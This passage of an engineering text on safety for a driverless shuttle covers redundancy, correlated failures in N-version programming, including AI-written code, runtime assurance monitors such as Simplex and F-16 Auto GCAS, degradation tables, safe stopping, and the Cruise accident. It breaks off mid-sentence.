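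Airbus builds its flight controls from pairs of computing channels and compares their outputs to detect faults. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the pair that controls the A310's slats and flaps, the wing surfaces that extend for slow flight. Two different programs run on different microprocessors. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay and the slats and flaps stop moving. This is acceptable because the crew has procedures for landing without them. The A330's main flight controls must keep working, so that aircraft has three primary and two secondary computers, each with a command channel and a monitor channel. When the two channels of one computer disagree, another computer takes over.

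Railways use the same arrangements in interlockings, which prevent signals from clearing two conflicting routes. Knight and Leveson report that Swedish State Railways ran two different programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. British Rail's Solid State Interlocking, first installed in 1985, uses three identical computers. If one disagrees, the other two disconnect it and continue as a pair. If those two disagree, the interlocking shuts down and the signals go to red. Two computers would be enough to stop trains safely, but the third lets trains keep running after one computer fails. This also helps safety, because staff have to authorise movements by hand when an interlocking is out of service.

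### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Identical computers can make the same mistake at the same time. N-version programming is meant to prevent this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and taking a vote on their outputs. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested.

Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each test produced 241 results. The students had 15 worked examples and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results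 with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input if failures were independent. That probability is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. It works out to 127 shared failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

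The programmers had made similar mistakes on the hard parts. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one of their programs fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half the faults found involved two or more programs, and every shared fault affected programs from both universities.

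Avižienis, the computer scientist behind the taxonomy of faults, errors and failures, had championed N-version programming. He and three former students criticized the experiment, arguing that its student programmers had worked without a rigorous development process, that the task was too small to allow real diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance.

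Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. The Los Angeles group had not reported testing whether its programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also dictated many algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's short one. The critics' best argument was that a stricter process might give a different result, but a later NASA experiment undermined it. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues, including one of the critics, produced 20 programs using a process close to the Los Angeles one and also had to reject independence.

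Voting greatly reduced failures in both experiments. In NASA's, it cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Knight and Leveson's figures show a fall from 700 failures per million tests to about 40. If their programs had failed independently, voting would have left only about one per million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures about fortyfold.

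AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students' programs | AI-written programs |
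|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Shared failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million tests, one program | 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, three voting | about 40 | 131 |

The AI-written programs failed less often individually but gained less from voting. One bad program accounted for more than half of their failures, and voting helped mostly by outvoting that program. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

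*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Three-version voting achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the versions came from the same model. Using several AI models to write redundant software should therefore bring some benefit, but the buyer shouldn't accept a reliability figure obtained by multiplying the versions' failure rates. Butler and Finelli had already pointed out that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

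### Two accidents with backups in place

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, measured its orientation and motion with two inertial reference units, one active and one on running standby. They had identical hardware and software, and the software came from Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, a value related to horizontal velocity grew too large for its 16-bit variable, because Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4. The overflow shut down the standby first and the active unit within a tenth of a second. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles hard over, and the rocket broke apart.

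The inquiry board found that the calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It also criticised the backup's design for assuming mainly random hardware failures, where shutting down the faulty unit and switching to a healthy one makes sense. With a software fault, the other unit is likely to have the same problem. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of shutting down. A shuttle running the same driving software on both computers could likewise lose both to one unusual laser scan.

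The Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 had three redundant air data inertial reference units, which supplied the flight computers with airspeed, angle of attack and other data. On 7 October 2008, during cruise at 37,000 feet, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. According to the Australian accident investigators' report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), the other two units worked normally throughout.

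The flight computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings but normally used the average of the first two. If either of those deviated significantly from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike well, but a further spike 1.2 seconds after the first got through, and the computers pitched the nose down for less than two seconds. The movement threw most of the unrestrained people into the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

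Comparing the flight computers with one another would not have helped, because they all applied the same rule to the same data. Using the middle of the three readings would have kept the value between those of the two healthy units, however large the spikes were. The ATSB found that design reviews and testing had missed the weakness, and that it had affected an aircraft's flight path only once in 28 million flight hours. Airbus then redesigned the rule. The shuttle fleet would reach 28 million hours in seven years, so a specifier should ask a supplier how the selection logic handles repeated and badly timed errors.

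### What to duplicate in a driverless vehicle

A shuttle needs two power supplies with separate batteries, isolated so that a short circuit in one cannot drain the other. Connecting every device to both supplies can undermine this isolation, because each device then links the two. Hodson and colleagues give an example in which an overvoltage on one supply disables devices connected to both, unless the designer has built them to block it. The data networks need separate cables and switches, routed so that one collision cannot cut both. They also need limits on how much each device can transmit, or one faulty device could flood a network with messages.

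A car's two hydraulic brake circuits both need a source of pressure, which the driver's foot can supply if the electronics fail. The shuttle has no pedal, so it needs two brake units that can each build pressure, with separate controllers and power supplies. A driver can also steer without power assistance, so a car can manage with one steering motor. The shuttle needs two motors, or one motor with two sets of windings, each with its own controller. Some mechanical parts, such as the rack that moves the wheels, will have no backup, so the designer has to make them strong and easy to inspect. Waymo's safety report describes a similar approach for its driverless cars, with backup braking, steering and power, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop.

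Redundant sensors need to be of different types, because low sun can blind six cameras of the same model at once while radar still works. But every extra sensor adds cost, wiring and testing, and how much redundancy a vehicle needs depends on where it drives and what it must still do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, propose a way to derive the amount of redundancy from these conditions.

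Their method starts from the operational design domain and lists the capabilities that each condition requires, such as measuring another vehicle's speed in fog. For each possible fault, the designer decides whether the vehicle must keep driving at reduced performance or only reach a safe stop, which determines how much of each capability must remain. In their example, perception must keep 70% of its normal performance if the vehicle drives on, but only 50% if it only has to stop. The method checks that enough capability remains overall and in each direction around the vehicle. Cost matters only for designs that pass both checks.

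Ferreira and Fallahi tested the method on an invented vehicle with 18 components, including eight sensors and two each of computers, networks and power supplies. The original design failed the directional check in six cases. The worst was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars failed. The design passed once the vehicle only had to stop after losing its cameras, laser sensors or radars. Even then, the rear camera was the only component that could be removed on its own. Moving sensors or combining their functions gave more options, and the best one cut estimated lifetime costs by 5.55%.

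All these numbers rest on invented inputs, so they don't justify removing a camera from a real vehicle. The cost estimate also leaves out towing and interrupted trips, which would become more common if the vehicle stopped after more kinds of fault. A bigger problem for the shuttle is that the example considers only one computer failing at a time, not a software mistake that disables both. If the specifier added that fault, no design that relied on those two computers alone could meet even the safe-stop requirement. The shuttle would need a separate device that could apply the brakes without either computer.

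## Supervising learned software while it runs

A separate device that can brake the shuttle without its main computers needs a way to tell when to brake. This is difficult when the driving software is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that training has adjusted to fit examples. Nobody can read the weights and list the situations in which the network will fail, which also makes accidents harder to explain.

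Running the network on more computers doesn't protect against its mistakes, because every copy makes the same ones. If it classifies a person carrying a large mirror across the street as open road, two-out-of-three voting will accept the result. Self-tests won't detect the fault either, because every processor works and every weight has its intended value. The fault is a gap in the training that existed before the shuttle left the factory. Training several different networks may help a little, but networks trained on similar data tend to fail together, as separately written programs do.

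A runtime monitor, which is simpler than the network it supervises, checks where each command would take the vehicle and overrules the network if the vehicle could not recover from there.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) questions the common belief that diverse software makes a system robust, and proposes guarding a complex program with a simple one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts a list, and a small verified routine checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead.

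A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no quick test of whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to accept any command that leaves the machine in a state from which a simple controller could still recover. The control loop repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, here the network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce by the next cycle.
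3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could keep the machine safe from that state onward.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, while recovery is still possible.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, state the condition formally. Let x be the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and let F(x, u) be its state one cycle later under command u. The set A contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in A, although a crash is certain. The monitor therefore uses a smaller set S inside A, chosen so that the simple controller b always keeps the machine within it:

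if x ∈ S, then F(x, b(x)) ∈ S.

The switch passes on the complex controller's command c only if F(x, c) ∈ S, and otherwise sends the simple controller's command b(x). A machine that starts in S then never leaves it, since both accepted commands and the simple controller's commands lead to states in S. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain the network without proving the guarantee again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and see the monitor as an addition to it.

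The guarantee depends on correct sensor readings and an accurate F. Sha also requires that the complex program's faults not corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and that the simple controller run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal control software is complex and optimised but should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

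### A shuttle approaching an obstacle

For a shuttle approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller can be full braking. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the deceleration, τ the delay before the brakes act and m the gap to leave at the end. The shuttle is in S if

d ≥ m + vτ + v²/2a.

A shuttle moving at 15 metres per second needs 34.6 metres to stop, given a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.3 seconds and a gap of 2 metres. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the network commands a steady speed at 36 metres, the shuttle would be 34.5 metres away one cycle later. That is just outside S, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes. It would have accepted the same command at 40 metres.

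The result is only as accurate as the figures in the formula. If the road is wet and the shuttle can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, starting to brake at 36 metres ends in a collision at about 10 metres per second. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for handling faults and hazards, describes a similar case in which neither the driving software nor the monitor allows for an icy road.

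A monitor that always assumed a wet road would be safer but slower. With 30 metres of clear road ahead, the permitted speed would drop from 13.8 to 10 metres per second, even on dry days. A better monitor would compare the vehicle's predicted movement with its measured movement and adjust its assumptions. Zheng and colleagues describe a related method by Fisac and others, which overrides a learned controller when predicted and measured movement diverge. Fisac and others demonstrated it on an aerial vehicle in sudden gusts.

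Real traffic is too complicated to calculate S in advance with one formula. A monitor can instead simulate the emergency manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it avoids every obstacle and ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even an unverified planner can then propose the manoeuvres, provided that a trusted monitor checks each one. If the planner fails to find a new manoeuvre, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. However, predictions become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

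Switching to full braking can also be unpleasant for passengers, and a simple switch may jump back and forth between controllers near the boundary. One remedy is to keep the simple controller in charge until a separate release condition is met. Another is to replace the switch with a filter that changes the command as little as possible. If B is the distance the shuttle has to spare, a common rule requires

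B(next cycle) ≥ (1 − γ) × B(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With 20 metres to spare and γ = 0.05, the shuttle may use up no more than 1 metre of its margin in the next cycle. Holding 15 metres per second for a tenth of a second would use 1.5 metres, so the filter brakes gently, at about 1.2 metres per second squared. The margin shrinks more slowly as the shuttle gets closer, and passengers feel a gradual slowdown.

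### Doers and checkers

Engineers now usually call this approach runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM International published F3269 in 2017 for its use in unmanned aircraft, and a later version permits filters as well as switches. The standard's architecture can include several recovery functions, such as one to avoid the ground and another to keep the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict, and Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that crosses a forbidden boundary because it pulls away from the ground first. A shuttle faces a similar conflict if braking for a cyclist would cause a lorry to hit it from behind, so the specification has to set priorities between hazards.

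The car industry often calls the same division doer and checker. The doer plans a path, and the checker tests it against simple rules, such as not hitting anything solid or needing more grip than the tyres have. The checker must meet the strict integrity level, but the doer can meet a lower one. Sha gives a precedent from aviation, where guidance software developed to assurance level C, a middle level, steers an autopilot developed to level A, the strictest.

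This division also makes testing easier. Suppose the shuttle's driving software would cause a fatal collision once in 10,000 hours if nothing intervened. To stay within the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the checker and its fallback would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 such collisions. Testers could show this with 95% confidence by running about 3,000 dangerous situations without a miss, whereas testing the whole vehicle would take 30 million hours without a death. But the test situations must resemble those in which the driving software fails, and those may be difficult for the checker too.

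### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

The checker's rules hold only in the conditions its designers considered, so the shuttle must also detect when it has left its operational design domain. It can measure some of the limits directly. Satellite positioning and a map show whether it is in the approved area, a thermometer shows when ice is possible, and a laser sensor that no longer detects distant buildings indicates fog.

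Unfamiliar objects are harder to recognise. A street can be dry, mapped and well lit and still contain something absent from the training data, such as a carnival float, which engineers call an out-of-distribution input. Monitoring software can look for such inputs by comparing the network's internal signals with those it produced on its training data. It can also run several networks and treat disagreement as a warning, although networks with the same gap in their training may agree on a wrong answer.

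A newer method uses the network's estimated uncertainty to set the safety margin. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2026 version by Yun and Azizan, in which the margin grows as the input becomes less familiar, so the vehicle loses performance gradually without an abrupt manoeuvre. If the network underestimates its uncertainty on an unfamiliar input, the margin will be too small and the method fails. Zheng and colleagues find the same weakness across the field, where researchers can often offer formal guarantees against physical hazards but rely heavily on testing for unfamiliar inputs.

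Even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms. If a shuttle checks its camera images ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. One false alarm per million checks would mean an alarm about every 28 hours for each shuttle, and 144,000 a year across the fleet. Responding only to alarms that persist would remove many of these, but a shuttle at full speed travels 7.5 metres during a half-second wait.

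### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot in the role of the complex controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot was unconscious or disoriented. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery at that moment, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

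Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

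The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

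The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can choose a smaller buffer for low flying, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Developers have changed the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers since 2010, both to widen protection and to reduce nuisance activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop Auto GCAS, reported after a July 2020 incident that the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division put the count at 12 or more aircraft and at least 13 pilots when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These counts are good evidence that the system works in service,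 but they don't give a success rate because they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain.

### Missed hazards and needless stops

A test of a similar NASA system for light aircraft shows how hard it is to protect against collisions while keeping false alarms low. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, found that the system prevented a collision in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. The system considers three escape manoeuvres, a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side, and acts only when the last one still safe is about to become unsafe.

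Hook and colleagues then fed it recordings of 8,241 real flights by Cessna 172s. It would have taken control at least once in 34% of them, and 6,757 times in 3,377 hours. They call these activations unrequired, but the count slightly overstates the problem because some occurred during practice emergency landings where a warning was justified, and a few resulted from errors in the recorded altitude.

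Most of the activations happened near runways, where aircraft fly low on purpose. The system already ignored threats inside a rectangle around each known runway, which raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66% in one month's data. But pilots approaching to land often triggered it just before they entered the rectangle, and noisy position data sometimes placed an aircraft outside it. A shuttle has a similar problem at bus stops and in narrow streets, where it must pass close to people and parked cars. At two needless interventions an hour, the fleet would have eight million a year.

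The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift door, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because an unnecessary reopening does little harm. For the shuttle, slowing gently also does little harm, but an emergency stop can throw standing passengers to the floor or cause a rear-end collision. The shuttle should therefore slow early on weak evidence and brake fully only when the evidence is strong or very little distance remains.

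Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. US investigators found that the Uber test vehicle in Tempe had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her. After identifying the danger, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms.

Sensors are a deeper problem for this approach. If the checker gets its list of objects from the same network as the planner, it will approve a path through any pedestrian the network missed. The F-16 avoids much of this problem because mountains don't move and its terrain map comes from earlier surveys, but no map can show where pedestrians will be. A shuttle's checker therefore needs its own sensors, preferably of a different type, and a simpler task, such as detecting anything solid in the path without identifying it. It will then sometimes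 brake for a drifting plastic bag or a metal plate in the road, so reducing missed hazards again causes more needless stops.

A monitor can detect a hazard correctly but too late to prevent an accident. If a child steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a shuttle moving at 15 metres per second, the shuttle will hit the child at about 10 metres per second even with full braking. Zheng and colleagues define the inevitable failure set as the states from which no command can prevent a failure. A monitor that reacts only to visible hazards can't keep the vehicle out of that set.

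The remedy is to plan for what the van might be hiding. The planner works out one path for an empty street and another for a child stepping out. Both paths share the same first few metres, and the planner keeps the speed low enough for either. With the figures used above, the shuttle would have to pass the van at no more than 10.9 metres per second. A vehicle that planned for the worst that every nearby person might do would hardly move, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

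The designer also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a system it depends on has failed, since a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is reasonable with a pilot on board. A shuttle without a working monitor is controlled only by the unverified network, so it should treat the monitor's failure as a serious fault and end its trip.

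A monitor that works well can hide a decline in the driving software. Zheng and colleagues report that a learned controller trained with a safety filter may never learn to avoid the errors that the filter corrects. The operator should therefore log every intervention by the monitor and count it against the driving software, even if the passengers noticed nothing.

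## Choosing degraded modes and a safe way to stop

A shuttle can still move after losing its runtime monitor, a radar or one of its two brake units. Often it should, because stopping immediately could leave it on a bend, a bridge or a level crossing. Engineers therefore decide in advance how fast, how far and for how long the shuttle may continue after each kind of fault, and record the limits in a degradation table.

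### Writing the table

Airlines use a similar document, the minimum equipment list. It names the items that may be out of order at departure, the restrictions that then apply and the deadline for repair, often three, ten or 120 days in the United States. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) applies the idea to automated vehicles. Each operating mode has a list of subsystems that must be free of faults, and a vehicle that loses one of them can drop to a mode with a shorter list and a narrower operational design domain. Unlike an airline captain, who can go through the list with a mechanic at the gate, the shuttle has to apply its table while moving and without help.

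A first version for the shuttle might look like this, with invented limits:

| Lost capability | What still works | Speed and area | Time limit | Next step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brake unit | The other unit, with half the braking force | 10 m/s, no steep hills | 10 minutes | Stop at the roadside |
| Forward radar | Cameras and laser sensors | 10 m/s, clear weather only | 30 minutes | Stop at the roadside |
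| One power supply | Everything, but with no backup | 10 m/s, towards a refuge | 2 minutes | Stop at the roadside |
| Sensors on the kerb side | The view ahead and to the other side | 5 m/s, straight on, to clear a junction | 20 seconds | Stop in lane |
| Runtime monitor | The driving software, unsupervised | 5 m/s, to the nearest roadside | 20 seconds | Stop in lane |
| Main computers | The separate braking device and a stored path | Brake at once | 6 seconds | Stay put, parking brake on |
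| Mobile network | All driving functions | Normal speed, current route | 5 minutes | Wait at a shuttle stop |

The rows list capabilities because mud on a radar and a broken radar call for the same response. A network outage could put much of the fleet in the last row at once.

The speed in the first row comes from the stopping distance, v²/2a. If the deceleration a halves, the shuttle can keep its old stopping distance by dividing its speed by √2. That gives 10.6 metres per second, rounded down in the table.

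The time limit comes from the failure budget. Suppose each brake unit fails once in 100,000 hours. One or the other then fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the chance that the survivor fails within the next T hours is 10⁻⁵ × T. The shuttle therefore loses all braking at a rate of

2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × T = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × T per hour.

The shuttle's budget for actuation is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a one-hour limit would use all of it and leave nothing for steering. A ten-minute limit would use a sixth of it. The calculation assumes independent failures, but the surviving unit may be working harder than before, so a cautious engineer would set the limit well below an hour.

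The same logic applies to twin-engined airliners on ocean routes. After an engine failure, the aircraft must be able to reach a suitable airport within an approved time, often 180 minutes, which determines the routes it may fly. A shuttle running on one power supply for two minutes at 10 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres. If the operator wants every such shuttle to reach a refuge, such as a bus bay or car park, every street on the network must be within 1.2 kilometres of one.

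The table also has to cover second faults, and its seven rows make 21 pairs. For most pairs, the designer can use the lower of the two rows' speeds and the shorter of their times, but the machine must still be able to take the next step down. A shuttle that has lost a brake unit and then its kerb-side sensors cannot pull over to the roadside, as the row for the brake fault specifies, because it might move into the path of a cyclist it can't see.

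Faults can also come and go. A loose connector may fail and recover several times a minute, and a shuttle that responded to each change would keep speeding up and slowing down. Once an equipment fault has moved the shuttle down the table, it should stay there until someone has found the cause.

### How long a stop takes

Stopping in lane is quickest and requires the least from a damaged vehicle, which only has to brake and hold its course. Stopping at the roadside also requires a gap, full steering and a clear view towards the kerb. Continuing to a refuge requires nearly everything the vehicle needs for ordinary driving.

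Braking at 3 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second, the shuttle stops in 5 seconds and 37.5 metres. If it takes half a second to detect the fault, it travels another 7.5 metres before braking, for a total of 5.5 seconds and 45 metres. The braking force also takes time to build up. For ordinary driving with standing or unrestrained passengers, the European Commission limits the rate of change of acceleration to 5 metres per second cubed. Building up the braking at that rate adds 0.3 seconds and about 4.5 metres.

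The same rules limit acceleration for such vehicles to 2.4 m/s² in ordinary driving, but allow more in an emergency. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the braking that leads to the minimal risk condition, the vehicle should aim for no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. A stop at 3 m/s² is therefore within the rules but rougher than standing passengers normally experience. At 2.4 m/s², the braking alone would take 6.25 seconds and 47 metres.

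The other two stops take much longer. In the table below, the shuttle brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, slowing to 5 metres per second on the way to the roadside and to 10 metres per second on the way to the refuge.

| Where the shuttle stops | Time from the fault | Distance | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| In lane | 5.8 seconds | 49.5 metres | Brakes, enough steering to hold the lane, and their power |
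| At the roadside, 100 metres ahead | 15 seconds | 100 metres | Also full steering and kerb-side sensors |
| In a refuge, 1 kilometre ahead | 102 seconds | 1,000 metres | Also route planning and the full view around the shuttle |

These are minimum times, which assume that the vehicle doesn't have to wait for a gap in traffic or at a red light. Every component in the last column must keep working for at least that long after the original fault. A backup battery that lasts ten seconds is enough only for the first stop. Its supplier should demonstrate how long an old battery lasts on a cold day with the brakes and steering drawing full current.

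The vehicle also needs a path to follow as it stops. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers mostly handle internal faults by triggering a fallback after the vehicle has detected the fault. But if the main computers have just failed, they can't plan a stopping path. They should therefore send the separate braking device an updated path several times a second while they still work. By the end of the stop, the last path they sent will be nearly six seconds old, and a pedestrian may have stepped into it, which is another reason for the braking device to have its own sensor.

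### Why the stopped state may still be dangerous

A minimal risk condition is only the least risky state the vehicle could reach. In *Automated vehicles*, a paper on how vehicles should leave this state, Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out that it may still be unacceptably risky. For example, a shuttle might stop on a level crossing or just past a bend. If its battery is burning, the passengers must get out, possibly into moving traffic. Even a good roadside position can become dangerous when the traffic changes.

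Kröger and Brettin cite earlier researchers who would judge such stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. For the shuttle, these can be multiplied together:

deaths per operating hour = stops per operating hour × hours standing per stop × deaths per hour of standing.

Suppose each shuttle stops in its lane once in 1,000 hours and stands there for 20 minutes on average. If the specifier limits deaths from these stops to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, a hundredth of the EU's indicative total, they may cause no more than one death in about 330,000 hours of standing. If the operator cleared each shuttle in five minutes, a stopping position four times as risky per hour would be acceptable. The whole fleet would stand in lanes for only about 1,300 hours a year, so the operator could not confirm the figure from accidents alone for centuries and would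 have to study near misses as well.

The draft of UN Regulation No. 185 specifies when a vehicle must fall back to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's name for the same state. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed guidance, the regulation doesn't specify how the vehicle gets there or where it ends up.

In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to a lower standard for vehicles without a human fallback. It proposed that every vehicle leaving its operational design domain should aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. The working group's experts had not fully explored how vehicles with and without a human fallback would differ. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that they recommended dropping the explanation of that difference until the next phase of work.

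Britain took up the subject in a paper of 22 September 2026, prepared for the working group's October meeting in Sydney. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the paper raised open questions about four matters:

- how to define a mitigated risk condition
- how to assess its risk
- whether and when the automated driving feature should deactivate afterwards
- what duties remain once the vehicle has stopped

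The paper also discussed what the vehicle should record and what the manufacturer should report after the stop, and gave three possible solutions for recording after a vehicle has left its operational design domain. Deactivation matters because, if the automation switches off at standstill, the shuttle might stop watching for traffic and recording events just as passengers start climbing out.

SAE's *ADS* (2026) identifies a gap in the draft reporting rules. Manufacturers must report cases where a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed, but not cases where it reached one in an unsafe location, a term the regulation doesn't define. They also need not report conflicts that occurred during a mitigated risk condition. A shuttle that stopped on a level crossing could therefore count as a success, and the near misses the operator most needs to study could go unreported.

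The gap already matters in Britain, where operators have been able to apply to run pilot services without safety drivers since spring 2026. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the draft's list of occurrences informs what operators must report, with the more urgent categories due within 24 hours or 30 days. The government settles the final list for each deployment, so it could add unsafe stopping places without waiting for the UN. Operators should log the position and duration of every stop in any case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that proposed UN guidance also covers reporting a loss of redundancy or capability that compromises driving, so some moves down the degradation table may be reportable before the shuttle stops.

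### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car began braking only just before it ran her over, then stopped. It should have stayed there because she was trapped underneath.

Instead, the car pulled over to clear the lane. Its software had classified the accident as a side-impact collision, Fortune (2024) reports. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour (3.4 metres per second) and dragged the woman 20 feet (6 metres). It apparently stopped only because one wheel was turning at the wrong speed, which the software treated as a fault. The woman survived with severe injuries.

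The software cleared the lane, which makes sense after a scraped door but not after hitting a pedestrian. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found three errors behind the manoeuvre, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

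Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account. Early on, it told some of them that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out the dragging. In several meetings its staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the whole event. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, citing a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the staff did not mention the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Cruise's later 30-day report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did mention the dragging.

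California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason was its failure, at a meeting on the morning after the accident, to disclose the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

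The fines were small for a company of that size:

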